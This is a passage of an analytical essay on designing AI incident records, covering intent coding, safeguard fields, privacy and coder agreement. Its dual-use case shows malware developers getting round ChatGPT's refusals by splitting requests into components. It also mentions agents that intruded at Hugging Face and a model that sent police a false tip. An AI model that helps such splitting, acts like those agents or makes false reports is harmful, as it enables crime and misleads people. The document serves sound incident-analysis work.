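VERIS does not fully separate what happened from who did it and why. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, "hacking" in VERIS covers attempts to "intentionally access or harm" information assets without authorization, so a coder has to judge intent before entering the action. "Misuse", which in VERIS means unapproved use of access, also describes the actor more than the behavior. When Hugging Face first disclosed its intrusion, "entered several internal systems without permission" would have been a safer entry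 than "hacking", because the owner of a system can usually establish whether it gave permission, even if nobody knows why the intruder came.

Standard codes make behavior easier to count, but they are slow to cover new kinds of attack. Anthropic found that MITRE's catalog of techniques has no code for an AI system that runs a whole attack without human help, although such use distinguished the most dangerous users. The behavior field should therefore combine codes with a short chronological description. VERIS offers limited help with recording the order of events, since its maintainers were only considering a way to record sequences for a future version.

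A safeguards field would list each relevant safeguard and mark it as absent, switched off, bypassed, failed or successful. It should also include how people discovered the incident, because a monitor that raised no alert is a failed safeguard. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) does not count an employee as an actor in a breach if their configuration error merely left an application open to attack. That is fair to the employee, but the record should still include the error so that engineers can find it.

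Some incidents need more than one record. Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* describes how its researchers create two linked entries when a breach at one organization leads to a breach at another. They do this because the first victim may need better protection against malware, while the second may need a stronger login. The Hugging Face intrusion could likewise have one entry for OpenAI's failed containment and another for the weaknesses the agents exploited at Hugging Face.

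The best precedent for recording doubtful intent is the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland database of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks. Its *Codebook* (2021) explains that researchers define terrorism differently, so the editors include cases broadly and let users filter them. If an editor doubts that an included case is really terrorism, they mark it "Doubt Terrorism Proper" and choose the most fitting of four alternatives: guerrilla action, another type of crime, conflict between or within groups, or "Lack of Intentionality".

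This is more informative than "unclear" because the editor has to say what is in doubt. A coder of AI incidents could similarly enter "undetermined" and list the leading alternatives, such as crime, authorized security testing, ordinary work or accident. For each proposed intent, the coder would need to name the actor it applies to, give a level of confidence and cite the supporting evidence. The "known" and "potential" markers described earlier could express confidence, as long as "known" required something like a court finding or the person's own messages.

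According to the Global Terrorism Database, the marker is systematically available only for attacks after 1997, so researchers can't use it to compare the 1980s with the 2000s. *Who Said We Were Terrorists?* questions how consistently events in the database are labeled and warns that the database's definitions affect later conclusions about groups and government policies. If an AI incident database adopted such a marker, its editors would need to apply it to old incidents too and test whether they all used it the same way.

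Finally, the design should allow for revisions. Coders for the Global Terrorism Database wait before coding an attack, because early reports sometimes name the wrong people, and they update entries when better evidence appears. AI developers can't always wait, since they may need to fix a safeguard the same day, but they can publish an early record and keep every version, with the date and reason for each change. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest marking dates as known, estimated or unknown. They point out that an incident's "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, so the form should ask for both.

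### A dual-use case in the new format

The Russian-speaking malware developers in OpenAI's October 2025 report are a good test case because much of the code they obtained could have had a legitimate use. The table's middle column shows what a reviewer could record after reading only the chat that produced code for reading saved browser logins. The right column adds the other evidence OpenAI published.

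| Field | One chat | With OpenAI's other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behavior | ChatGPT wrote code that reads logins stored in a browser | ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, but wrote that code and code that uploads files through a Telegram bot |
| Known outcome | None | None; OpenAI identified no victim |
| Possible outcome | Theft of passwords | Theft of passwords and files |
| Safeguards | No refusal | Refusals worked for direct requests; users got around them by asking for components |
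| Actor | One account holder | Russian-speaking users with several accounts |
| Inferred intent | Undetermined; ordinary programming or crime | To build malware |
| Confidence | – | Potential, but strongly supported |
| Evidence of intent | None beyond the request | Refused requests for malware, posts in a criminal Telegram channel, the same code refined across conversations |
| Revision | First entry | Intent, actor and safeguards updated after account review |

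Most of the changes are in the lower half of the table. The reviewer's original description of the code remains correct, and "undetermined" was a reasonable entry at the time. If investigators later found the code on a victim's computer, an editor would add the theft to the known outcomes. If the users turned out to be security testers working with a client's permission, the editor would revise the entry for intent but not the one for behavior.

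An engineer can learn from the safeguards row that ChatGPT's refusals applied to individual requests, while the users spread their project over many. This supports OpenAI's practice of looking for patterns in an actor's behavior.

The intent row also helps predict how users would respond to a block. These users had already adapted once, by asking for parts after ChatGPT refused to supply the whole. If OpenAI blocked only the two components in the table, these users would probably divide the work differently. An honest programmer facing the same block would be more likely to complain or use another tool.

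### Privacy and effort

A full log can contain a user's medical questions, passwords or business plans. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

Deleting logs quickly protects users, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. Anthropic took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had done this under a 30-day limit, the log would have been gone by then. Keeping every log for years would expose millions of people for the sake of a few investigations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where serious incidents are more likely, for example when an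 agent can make purchases or handles weapons-related content.

The public record needs much less detail than the company's own file. In the malware case, readers can learn the main lesson from the words "several linked accounts" without any names. But deleting names does not guarantee anonymity, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered identities from supposedly anonymous data. The safest method is to publish a summary of the evidence and let authorized investigators see the original. Precise wording also matters. The Global Terrorism Database favors phrases such as "was charged in connection with the attack" and leaves out people only loosely linked to an attack.

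Full investigations also take much more work than short records. Suppose, using invented figures, that a short record takes 15 minutes and a full investigation takes 200 hours. For 1,000 incidents, short records would take 250 hours and full investigations 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. Fully investigating only the five most serious incidents would take 1,000 hours. The Decoder reports that METR expects a thorough investigation to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

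The European Commission's reporting templates, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, already divide reporting into stages. A company first answers simple questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. This is practical, but such broad questions can produce vague answers. The first report should at least record the model version, the state of the safeguards and where the logs are kept, because these become harder to recover over time.

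### When coders disagree or choose "unclear"

More fields also give coders more opportunities to disagree, including about outcomes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts read the same reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of each kind of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones, compared with 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act.

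Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that intent is not the only subjective field. Whether a €40,000 loss counts as severe harm is a judgment, even if the loss itself is easy to verify. The study combined intent with two other fields in its agreement score, so it does not show whether intent was harder to code than severity. MIT also ran each language model three times on the same incidents. The most consistent model gave the same answer 94 percent of the time and the least consistent 69 percent. A database could run its model several times and have a person review the incidents where the answers differ.

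The label "undetermined" is easy to misuse. A tired coder can choose it to save time, and a company can choose it to avoid admitting that its customers are criminals or that its own staff were careless. If the database accepted the label without question, its records would reflect uncertainty but be of little use to anyone trying to stop the next attack.

Editors could ask for a reason whenever someone marks a field "unknown". The evidence may not exist, the company may have it but refuse to share it, two sources may conflict, or nobody may have looked yet. These reasons call for different responses. An editor can close a case if no evidence exists, but should set a date to review one that nobody has examined.

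Editors can also compare coders by assigning incidents to them at random. If one coder then marks 10 percent undetermined and another marks 40 percent, they probably have different standards, and a colleague should recheck some incidents from both. Companies are harder to compare because their incidents differ. A regulator could instead inspect the logs behind a random sample of each company's undetermined cases. Penalizing companies for having many such cases would be a mistake, since they could lower the number by guessing.
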